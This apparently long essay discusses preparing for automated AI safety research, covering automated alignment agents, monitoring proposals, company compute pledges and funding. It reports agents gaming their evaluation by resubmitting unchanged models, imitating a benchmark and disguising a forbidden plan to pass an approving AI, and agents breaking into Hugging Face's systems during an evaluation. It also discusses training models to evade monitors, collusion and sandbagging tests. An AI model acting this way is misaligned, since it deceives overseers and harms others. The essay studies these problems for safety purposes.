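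According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The researchers kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents, and on all ten problems the leading method also beat the original model on that benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

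Chen and colleagues rightly don't consider this a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea without seeing a score, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. Anthropic's headline figures for deception make the difference look especially large because Anthropic compares the agents' winning methods, which closed 85%, with the average human proposal, which closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

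Human guidance didn't help either. The agents did about as well in 30 further runs that started from one of the human ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This counts against the view that human insight multiplies the value of AI labour, at least on problems with good benchmarks. But the agents still depended on earlier human work. On the problem of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their attempts used one published technique, and removing the survey of earlier research lowered their score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares single runs. When they trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. People had already done most of the work that is hard to check by deciding what counts as deception and finding several ways to measure it.

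One of the study's tests more closely resembles the plan to have each AI system align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had completed only part of its alignment training. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little work, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten chosen problems.

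A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that approved methods. None of this affected the reported results. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share some of the agents' blind spots, and it relied partly on agents writing down what they intended. Anthropic thinks the monitor probably caught most of the cheating but warns that it might not do so with future models.

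A version of the paper on Anthropic's website has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The other title describes the evidence better because it includes the qualifier "well-characterized". In an earlier success, agents also worked on a problem where they could score their progress. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

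Even measurable problems can be slow to work on. The agents could make 150 attempts because each took only half an hour of training. If a misbehaviour appeared only after an AI had worked for three days, 150 tests would take 450 days run one after another, or three months if five agents ran them in parallel. Chen and colleagues expect that safety research may fall behind capabilities research for this reason.

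### Two questions without a score

The same model did much worse when it had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it was designed for.

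For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both of which mean rejection.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to hit errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents lacked judgement. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that the detector it had been looking for couldn't exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that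 paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Nobody found the papers convincing, so this isn't the failure that Bowkis and colleagues fear. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

The AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human graders. In up to fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for work that the human graders rejected outright. These results might mean that AI is better at judging research than at doing it, which would help a lot with checking, but both papers were bad, so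 the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

The study also suggests how much work careful checking takes. It covers only two papers because in-depth grading takes an expert days per paper, and its graders had already spent months on the same questions. A company with thousands of AI-written papers won't have such a grader for each, and ordinary peer review is much less reliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee.

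Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The instructions required a paper and didn't let an agent report that it had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. However, the team repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and most of the same problems appeared. That agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

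### When to start work on checking

One argument for waiting is that Anthropic's agents needed little special groundwork. A person who had spent 2025 devising fixes for these ten problems by hand would have seen agents produce better ones within a day or two. The same applies to the engineering in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. Judgement may also improve without special effort. Agents that did more reasoning wrote better papers than those in the pilot runs, and the team plans to try newer models. Carlsmith accepts that people could start automating safety research too early and waste time that the next improvement in AI would have saved.

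But Anthropic's agents had the advantage of benchmarks that people had already built. Chen and colleagues point out that no benchmarks exist for new or rare kinds of misbehaviour, so agents have nothing to measure their progress against. More capable AI could also make checking harder before making it easier. The graders found the agents' papers dense and confusing, which made the papers easy to reject. A later model might write clearly, choose respectable datasets and still draw the wrong conclusion, and a reviewer with a day to check the paper would be much less likely to notice.

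The two sides differ mainly on whether AI's good judgement on tasks that people can mark will extend to tasks that they can't. Waiting does little harm if it will. If it won't, a company will find out in time only if it has already developed a way to check research of that harder kind. So the results support leaving well-measured problems for agents to fix, and starting now on ways to judge work on other problems, including the metrics and test sets that agents would need.

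Repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models would be a good start, because it would show whether judgement is improving. This would take a few thousand dollars, some computing power and several days of experts' time per question. Trials of human reviewers need to start earliest. Agents could write hundreds of papers with hidden flaws overnight, but people would still have to read them. If each reviewer needs to judge 50 papers before the trial can show which checking methods help, and each paper takes two days, the trial would take about five months of full-time work, nearly half of a 12-month window.

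## What can be prepared now, and how long it keeps its value

Trials of human reviewers need to start early because people can only read so fast. The case for starting other kinds of preparation now is less obvious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) offers a test for what people can leave to later AI, in response to a sceptic who thinks only alignment is worth working on beforehand. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, whatever else people have prepared, and that an aligned one can solve the remaining problems itself.

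MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right for some work, such as searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who screens compounds today helps only the patients who need treatment before AI would have found the same drugs. If the chemist finds a drug in 2027 that AI would have found in 2030, patients get it three years earlier.

But a problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and then own the superintelligence that could have stopped them. Some opportunities also close early. Countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted almost 60 years.

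Other work, such as negotiating treaties, building institutions and training officials, takes a long time however clever the AI is, because it depends on people, who won't think or meet any faster. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would be finished only after 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through normal progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

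Finally, early work can let AI start helping sooner. People can collect specialised data, write precise questions and build the software that lets a model work on them. If agents triple the pace of research, connecting them three months sooner adds six months' worth of work, before subtracting any losses.

The sceptic's argument makes an exception for alignment, so the test needs some adjustment for safety research. Here the helper is an AI researcher at about the level of a human expert, which nobody yet fully trusts, rather than an aligned superintelligence. People need ways to check its work from its first day, so they can't leave it to develop all of them. Fixing a well-measured fault in a model is more like screening drugs by hand.

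Suppose useful agents will arrive in 24 months, and a company will need to rely on their research six months later. Anything the agents can finish within those six months can wait. But if the company needs a secure building that takes 18 months to construct, it has to start construction within the next 12 months, even if agents could design the building in an afternoon.

### Procedures that are ready for the next model

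Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gives the most detailed list of technical preparations in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). He separates pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people have already designed, from research automation, in which AI also takes over the search for new ideas. He thought the AI of April 2025 was good enough for many pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that it could do research.

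He wants procedures that improve as soon as somebody plugs in a new model, as AI coding tools do. His main example is trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers have reason to trust watches an untrusted one. Before a new model arrives, the safety team prepares tests of whether it would collude with the model it watches, is deliberately underperforming, or shows signs of serious misalignment. The team also automates the work it wants the model to do, such as attacking the company's safeguards. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and puts it to work under a monitor.

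A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so researchers need a way to measure or reduce that awareness before they rely on its alignment scores. A team can work out now which of these steps must come first, and that order will probably stay useful longer than the software that implements the steps.

Hobbhahn expects AI to build tests before it can do AI research in general, because the work is narrower and easier to specify. He imagines agents maintaining a million complex test scenarios around the clock. At first, people would decide which threats matter. Good scenarios would be complicated for the agent but simple to score. For instance, an agent might spend hours on a realistic programming job that is scored only by checking whether a particular file contains a forbidden string.

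The time needed to build such a system is uncertain. One researcher who wanted to set up automated safety research outside the big companies guessed that the infrastructure alone could take more than two years. That guess now looks high for the software, since agents can do much of the engineering. Agreeing on access to models and deciding who may approve their work could still take months.

Hobbhahn's forecast for research automation also needs an update. He describes stages in which AI handles projects of 30 minutes, then four hours, then eight hours or more, and finally months, while its ideas improve from mostly useless to as good as a top researcher's. OpenAI's agents can already handle some tasks that take a few days, but the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the length of the projects AI can handle has grown faster than the quality of its ideas.

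This makes some of his preparation less urgent than it was in 2025. A team that spends six months building test software by hand may finish just as agents become able to write it in a weekend. People still need to decide which threats to test for and what counts as passing.

### Metrics and written proposals

Hobbhahn expects that once agents can produce research cheaply, safety researchers will spend their time choosing projects and judging the results. He recommends preparing for both. For judging, he wants a large set of hard-to-game metrics to help pick out the good proposals from thousands, since people would have little time to understand each one.

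Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a monitor, and only ten are real improvements. If a test passes all ten and 2% of the others, about 30 changes pass, and about 20 of those are useless. A second test with the same error rate would remove nearly all of the 20 if its errors were independent of the first test's. The benefit shrinks if both tests share a blind spot, or if the agents have learned to exploit both. Hobbhahn therefore wants people to study how a model might game each metric, as well as build more metrics.

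Agents can write much of the code for a new test, but people still have to decide what it should measure, as they did for the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used. A good definition of sabotage might stay useful for years, but a set of test questions loses its value once models reach the top score or the questions appear in their training data.

Hobbhahn suggests choosing projects in advance by writing many research proposals that agents can carry out later. In fields he expects AI to speed up a lot, he thinks researchers might spend a meaningful part of their time on proposals instead of experiments.

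Asking an AI to "solve alignment" leaves it to decide what the problem is and what would count as a solution. A usable proposal for the monitoring experiment would specify which agents to test, how to confirm that each security hole can be exploited, and what result would change the company's mind. Proposals this specific suit research that splits into many separate experiments better than research with a long series of steps that each depend on the last.

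Proposals also go out of date. If a researcher writes 50 of them at two days each, and half are obsolete when good agents arrive, the researcher has spent 100 days to save the 50 days it would have taken to write the other half during the window. That is worthwhile if a day then is worth more than two days now, but not if the agents can write equally good proposals themselves. The poor judgement of this year's agents suggests that they can't yet. A team can waste less work by writing down the question and the standard of evidence now, and letting agents fill in the technical details later for the models then in use.

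### Methods that improve with more computing power

A company that wanted to spend much more on safety might not know how. Hobbhahn asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable improvement. Developers already have such a method for capabilities, since larger training runs have given fairly predictable gains over many orders of magnitude. A clever safety idea may help once and then bring no further gains, however much more a company spends on it.

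Hobbhahn's best candidate is to train two models against each other. One is a monitor, and the other learns to get harmless stand-ins for dangerous actions past it. Developers then use the monitor on an ordinary model that hasn't been trained to evade monitoring, which should leave a margin of safety. He thinks that with the right setup, a company could spend more than $1 million on this and see the monitor steadily improve.

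This is a conjecture, but testing it would be fairly cheap. A team could train monitors with $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million of computing power, then test each on kinds of attack left out of its training. If the catch rate rose with each increase in spending, the company would have some reason to spend $10 million. If it rose only for familiar attacks, the extra spending wouldn't be making the monitors better at catching new ones. Even a good result wouldn't show that the trend continues for agents much cleverer than those in the test.

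Hobbhahn thinks the biggest obstacle is a shortage of varied, realistic environments. Researchers too often test monitors in narrow settings that make the defender's job easier than in practice. Agents can help build better environments. A trained monitor may last for only one generation of models, but a method that reliably turns computing power into safety could last for several. It would also give a company a use for any AI labour it reserved for safety.

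### Why build something that AI will soon replace

Hobbhahn expects almost all of this preparation to be "bitter-lessoned" by AI systems that match top human safety researchers. The term refers to computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Hobbhahn still recommends the work because he wants a head start of at least a few months or years. That would let each AI system, as soon as it arrived, help make the next one safer.

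Suppose a company trains a new model every four months, and its safety team needs two months to build procedures for working with each one. The team then gets two months of help from each model before the next one appears. If the procedures were ready on the first day, the team would get four months. Even if the procedures were useless a year later, they would have doubled the help the team got from three models.

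The argument works only for things that AI can use but can't yet build. If a model could write the procedures in a day, preparing them would bring the team's work forward by one day, not two months. In April 2025, the things AI could use but not build included a lot of software. They include less now, and what remains mostly requires someone to decide what the software should do.

Claude Sonnet 5's work on aligning an early Opus 4.8 supports Hobbhahn's aim of using each AI system to help align its successor. But Sonnet 5 relied on an existing automated audit, which suggests that the audit was the part worth preparing in advance.

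### Buildings, habits and governments

Some preparation keeps its value because AI can't do much to speed it up. Hobbhahn's examples are physical security, organisational habits, and winning a company's support for expensive safety methods. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra mentions physical infrastructure, adoption of AI by governments, and public agreement. Both expect these tasks to take months or years, but neither gives measured lead times, so a planner would have to ask the people who do such work.

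Physical security for an AI company could mean better-protected hardware or a data centre that is harder to enter. Hobbhahn thinks a single improvement might take months or years. For biological defence, Cotra would stockpile protective equipment and vaccines before AI makes a dangerous pathogen easier to create. Later AI could improve the design in both cases, but somebody still has to get permission, buy materials and build things. A locked room will protect several generations of models, although the company may have to replace the equipment inside.

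Changing an organisation's habits is also slow. Hobbhahn thinks safe handling of advanced AI may require a culture more like an army's than a start-up's. For example, staff might need a second person's approval before giving an agent new permissions, even when this delays a launch. An AI system could write this rule in seconds, but a company can only find out whether staff follow it by seeing what they do when they are busy, so it needs to practise while mistakes still do little harm.

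Funders have similar problems. Cotra described how a grant at Open Philanthropy usually began with a fairly junior employee and passed through two to four levels of approval. Nobody would trust a junior employee to decide on a billion dollars of AI labour, so the foundation would need a different process, which it could design now and try on smaller grants. The process should remain useful whichever AI models are best, unless AI takes over much of the foundation's own work.

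Governments may adopt AI more slowly than the companies they regulate. Cotra compares this to giving companies fast cars and regulators horses and buggies. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. They recommend changing the rules, arranging confidentiality agreements for future models, and training staff. Rules for approving any suitable model could last for years, while a contract for one named model could be out of date within months.

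Public agreement may take longest. Cotra thinks an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI takes years to become familiar enough for leaders to consider it. AI could help draft the terms, but people from both countries would still have to meet, agree and persuade others at home. General concern about AI is already common. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, against 27% who thought the pace about right. But people who share this concern may still disagree about a particular treaty, or about using the extra time for safety research.

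MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of the intelligence explosion, their name for very rapid progress driven by AI. One possible event is AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. Such a trigger can become outdated. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads rose quickly in 2026, so if people spend two years negotiating how to measure 50%, AI may pass it before they finish.

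### Whether companies will give AI labour to safety

Even complete technical preparation could achieve little if a company used its AI for something other than safety. Cotra said none of the companies' plans gave a figure for the share of human or AI labour that would go to safety at the critical time. A later AI system can't fill this gap by working harder, because its owner decides what it works on.

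Sceptics argue that competition will keep companies from redirecting much AI labour to safety. If the leading company moves its AI from capabilities to safety, the company behind it can catch up. Cotra adds that customers mostly pay for ordinary products, so the same AI labour would earn more elsewhere. Sceptics also point out that AI companies already employ thousands of able people and assign only a small minority to safety. A company that justifies this by saying its rival is a few months behind could give the same reason when its researchers are AI systems.

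Defenders of the plan reply that the danger will be more obvious by then, so companies may act differently, and that companies may not need to change the share of labour they give to safety. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, 50 of them on safety, and later gains AI labour equal to 100,000 researchers. If it kept the same 5% share, the equivalent of 5,000 would work on safety. That might be enough if extra labour helps safety research more than it helps capabilities research, which depends more on computing power. It would probably be too little if the safety problems grew faster than the workforce.

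#### The 2023 pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment programme is the clearest test so far because the company pledged a specific share of its computing power. In July 2023 it promised 20% of what it had secured by then. Less than a year later, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips, even though the team's total computing budget never came close to 20%. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker figure that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

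The terms were vague from the start. Quartz reported that one person told Fortune that OpenAI never settled whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. The total was also easy to misread. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira described the pledge that month as 20% of the company's computing resources, without mentioning that it covered only those OpenAI had already secured.

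That limit matters a lot in a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI's computing power tripled every year after the pledge. A team that received 5% of the 2023 amount each year would have about 0.2% of the company's total in the fourth year, or about 0.7% on the more generous reading of 20% each year. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given the team a negligible share by the time automated research became possible.

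In August 2024, after the team had gone, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20% of the company's computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* (2024). Those efforts could include protecting products already in use, whereas the 2023 pledge was for a team that worked on future superintelligence. OpenAI could therefore meet the new version while using very little computing power for the original purpose.

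The episode supports the prediction that companies won't redirect enough labour, but it isn't good evidence that competition is the reason. Cotra thinks OpenAI had a much larger lead over its rivals a few years ago than in 2025. If a company with that lead didn't deliver the computing power, reducing competition may not be enough. The critics quoted by Fortune blamed a preference for launching products, which even a company with no close rival might have.

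#### What companies did in 2026

More recent events make the strongest version of the competition argument look wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held off on its largest planned training run while it improved its safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta, which was speeding up. In November, Anthropic also accepted a disadvantage while its rivals continued, when it decided to delay a model and move staff to safety.

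OpenAI also accepted a continuing increase in computing power for its new monitoring system, which the company estimates at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The Spanish technology site Xataka explains in *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* that this is extra computing power on top of the AI use that the system watches. It therefore differs from the similar figure in the 2023 pledge, and is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If the system watched half of OpenAI's use of its models, the total computing power used would rise by 10%. The system guards present models, so it is mostly near-term work.

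These cases suggest that companies will pay for safety when their own systems have caused trouble and the remedy is clear. Research on future systems meets neither condition. Freed computing power also does not automatically go to safety, as OpenAI showed that August when it shifted from Astra to other models.

In September 2026, Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access. So OpenAI delivered a weaker version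 of its promise in about nine weeks. It may have helped that evaluators can tell the public whether they were given access, while outsiders could not check how many chips the Superalignment team received.

The White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to use internal controls, an external auditor and an independent committee. The terms that The National lists don't specify what share of computing power or labour should go to safety research.

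#### Commitments that would hold their value

A better commitment would be a share of the company's current computing power, recalculated every quarter to keep pace with its growth. It would name the team that controls the chips, require reasonably modern hardware, and define what counts as safety research. Cotra would like companies to report how much human labour and how much internal AI use go to safety and to capabilities. Outsiders could then notice a broken promise before a team dissolved.

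MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to negotiate this early: rivals who don't know which of them will win can agree to limits that the eventual winner would reject. For example, they say the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. If competition law allowed it, AI companies might similarly accept equal minimum shares for safety while the race is close, but a company far ahead would have less to gain from such a deal.

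Researchers may also lose influence as AI automates more of their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They could use the same influence to demand computing power for safety. But a company that can replace most of its researchers with AI has less reason to meet their demands.

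Outside funders can pay for some AI labour, but on a smaller scale. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total at more than £27 million ($34 million), about 3% of the $1 billion in Hobbhahn's question. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power. The fund also hedges against preparation becoming outdated, since OpenAI wants it to support research that would matter even if today's main methods stopped working.

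Anthropic's planned public benefit fund could be far larger. The company said in October 2026 that it would give the fund 5% of its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* lists donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and work on AI's effect on jobs as possible uses. It doesn't list safety research, so a safety group can't count on this money.

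Even a rich funder might be unable to buy what it needs. Cotra warns that the leading company could keep its best models to itself, or that high demand could make computing power too expensive. She expects AI labour to be on sale at least at the start of the window. To protect itself against high prices, a foundation could buy chips and rent them out until it needs them, or hold shares in companies that profit when computing power is scarce. But the chips would age, and the foundation would still need permission to run the latest models on them. It would have to negotiate that access in advance, while several companies still wanted its business.

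### How the items compare

The table's lead times and estimates of useful life are rough judgements, and several would change under a forecast of faster or slower AI progress. For most items, the underlying decisions stay useful even though the details soon go out of date.

| Preparation | What people would produce now | Lead time | Could later AI do it? | How soon it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
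| Automated safety procedures | Tests and monitoring that accept any new model | Weeks to months for software, longer for access and approval | Most of the engineering, but not the choice of threats | Software within a model generation or two; the order of checks more slowly |
| Metrics that resist gaming | Definitions of misbehaviour and several independent tests | Months of expert work | Much of the code, but people must settle what to measure | Test questions within months; good definitions over years |
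| Written research proposals | Precise questions and standards of evidence | Days per proposal | Perhaps soon; present agents lack judgement | Technical details within months; some questions over years |
| Methods that improve with computing power | Small trials showing whether more spending brings more safety | Unknown, perhaps years | Partly, once the goal is measurable | A trained monitor within a generation; the method possibly after several |
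| Physical security and stockpiles | Secure sites, protected hardware and medical supplies | Months to years | Designs, but little of the construction | Over years, with replacement of some equipment |
| Organisational habits | Approval rules and practice in following them | Months to years | It can draft rules, but people must learn them | Slowly, while people remain in charge |
| Government adoption of AI | Procurement rules, confidentiality agreements and trained staff | Months to years | Paperwork and some training | Contracts for one model within months; general rules over years |
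| Public agreement | Familiar policy options and agreed triggers | Years | Drafts and analysis | Slowly, though AI progress can overtake a trigger |
| Company commitments of computing power and labour | A published share, a named team and outside checks | Months or more of negotiation | No, because the owner controls the labour | Fixed amounts within a year or two; shares last until the company drops them |
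| Outside money for AI labour | A fast approval process, access agreements and protection against high prices | Months | Some of the grantmaking | Chips over a few years; access agreements when companies change their terms |

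## What preparation costs in other work forgone

A researcher who spends six months writing metrics for automated research could have spent them fixing the monitors for current AI agents, working on alignment theory, or persuading a government to slow AI down. The metrics therefore have to be worth more than the best of those alternatives. The comparison has changed since 2024 because money for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people who know how to use it.

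### What is scarce

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder and known until recently as Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, and its estimates add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025. Many of these figures are guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and the 2025 total omits two of the funders, but the rise would be steep even if the totals were far off.

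The workforce has grown more slowly. A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time workers at about 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work, up from a combined 400 in 2022. The technical group had been growing by about 21% a year and would reach roughly 730 by late 2026 at that rate. The estimate covers organisations known for AI safety and leaves out many academics.

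It probably also leaves out many people inside the AI companies, since it counts only 85 technical safety staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows and bug bounty participants. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the figure too low, but none would give its own.

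Conference papers suggest that AI safety research has grown, but that little of it is in the areas preparation needs. An AI model classified every paper accepted at three leading AI conferences, and labelled 8.3% of those from 2026 as AI safety, up from 0.3% in 2019. Of the 2,328 safety papers over the whole period, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Only 53 were about monitoring, and nine were about control, which aims to get safe work out of an AI system even if it is misaligned. Much control research appears outside conferences, so the true gap is smaller, but few people can have years of experience in it.

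Beth Barnes, who founded METR, says the organization can raise the money to grow to many times its size but can't find the people. It has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of her interview with Business Insider. Coefficient Giving says staff time also limits its grants more than money does.

New recruits help only after a delay. *It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon. If someone has a year in which to make a difference and takes three months to learn the field and find a job, nine useful months remain, and each further month of hesitation uses up more than 10% of them. Experienced researchers also have to train the newcomers, which takes time from their other work.

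Money is still short for small projects. One open funding round in 2026 received 581 applications and its reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million paid for 33.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, Coefficient Giving's entire $1 billion would cover about a week. A nonprofit can afford to write definitions and test small monitors, but preparation that needs very large training runs has to happen inside a company, where it uses computing power that could otherwise go to the company's next model.

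Preparation also competes for the attention of the people in charge. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A safety team that fights such a launch uses influence it might have saved to argue for next year's computing budget, but if it holds back, the model is released with fewer objections.

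Political effort is limited too. Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, thinks the best chance for timely, strong regulation was lost in 2025, when industry lobbying weakened the main American bills. A funder with too few researchers to hire may be unable to spend the surplus on politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* (2026) notes that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and depend on small donors.

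### A break-even sum

Suppose a safety team is deciding whether to spend a few months on preparation. The work pays for itself if

p × r × s × m > c

where p is the chance that the window comes in the form the team expects, r is the share of the work that is still usable by then, and s is how many months of delay the work would save if all of it were usable. The speed-up from AI is m, and c is the cost of the preparation in team-months. A month of the team's other work counts as one, so a month saved while AI makes the team ten times as fast counts as ten.

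If s = 2 and m = 10, a pessimist who sets both p and r at 0.3 expects preparation to return 1.8 team-months, while an optimist who sets p at 0.5 and r at 0.6 expects 6. If the project takes three team-months, the optimist should do it and the pessimist shouldn't, even though they agree about how fast AI will be. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Since the formula only multiplies, halving any input halves the result. It matters more which input could be furthest from the truth:

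| Change to the example | Pessimist's return | Optimist's return |
|---|---|---|
| None (two months saved, tenfold speed-up) | 1.8 | 6 |
| AI makes the team only three times as fast | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Agents could have done the preparation in three days | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Without preparation, the team would have waited nine months | 8.1 | 27 |

The estimates of the chance of the expected window, the usable share and the speed-up could each plausibly be wrong by a factor of two or three. The estimate of the delay, s, could be wrong by a factor of 20, so the answer depends mainly on s. If agents can write the test software over a long weekend, writing it by hand now saves only that weekend. If the team would otherwise spend nine months of the window recruiting and training reviewers, even the pessimist should spend up to eight months now getting them in place.

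A team can also do only part of the preparation. Suppose the first month of preparation would save a month and a half of delay, and the second only another half-month. The pessimist expects to gain 1.35 team-months from the first and 0.45 from the second, so only the first is worth a month of the team's time. The optimist expects to gain 4.5 and 1.5, so both are worth it. Much of the disagreement about preparation may be about whether the second month is worthwhile.

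Counting a month of the team's other work as one team-month is a simplification. If the team is the only one able to close a dangerous hole in a monitor, a month of its other work might be worth three, and a three-month preparation project would need to return nine team-months to break even. If five teams could use the result, the optimist's estimate rises from six team-months to 30. Preparation therefore looks best when it produces shared tools and worst when it occupies people whom nobody else can replace this year.

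The work forgone is hardest to value when people move to AI safety from outside AI. Rodriguez asks listeners who work on global health and animal welfare to make this switch, and admits that it is painful to ask. Rodriguez argues that the other problems will still be there if the world gets through the next few years. But working on malaria later would not help the children who die of it in the meantime. Hanson objected to this kind of shift in 2019, telling AI Impacts that AI risk already took up far too large a share of the people thinking seriously about the future. He would divide them among possible futures roughly by probability, with some extra weight for how bad each would be.

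### Repairing the systems in use now

Problems that AI agents have already caused have the strongest claim on safety researchers' time, since nobody has to estimate p for them. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted several days. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

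The attack also took time from some of the people who could be preparing for automated research. METR and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, both investigated it. They presumably learned things about how groups of agents cooperate that will matter during the window, but they didn't choose what to study or when.

Preparation also competes with work on malicious use. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the ability of language models to help hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. His example was a series of attacks in late 2025, allegedly by a group working for the Chinese state, that used Anthropic's coding tool.

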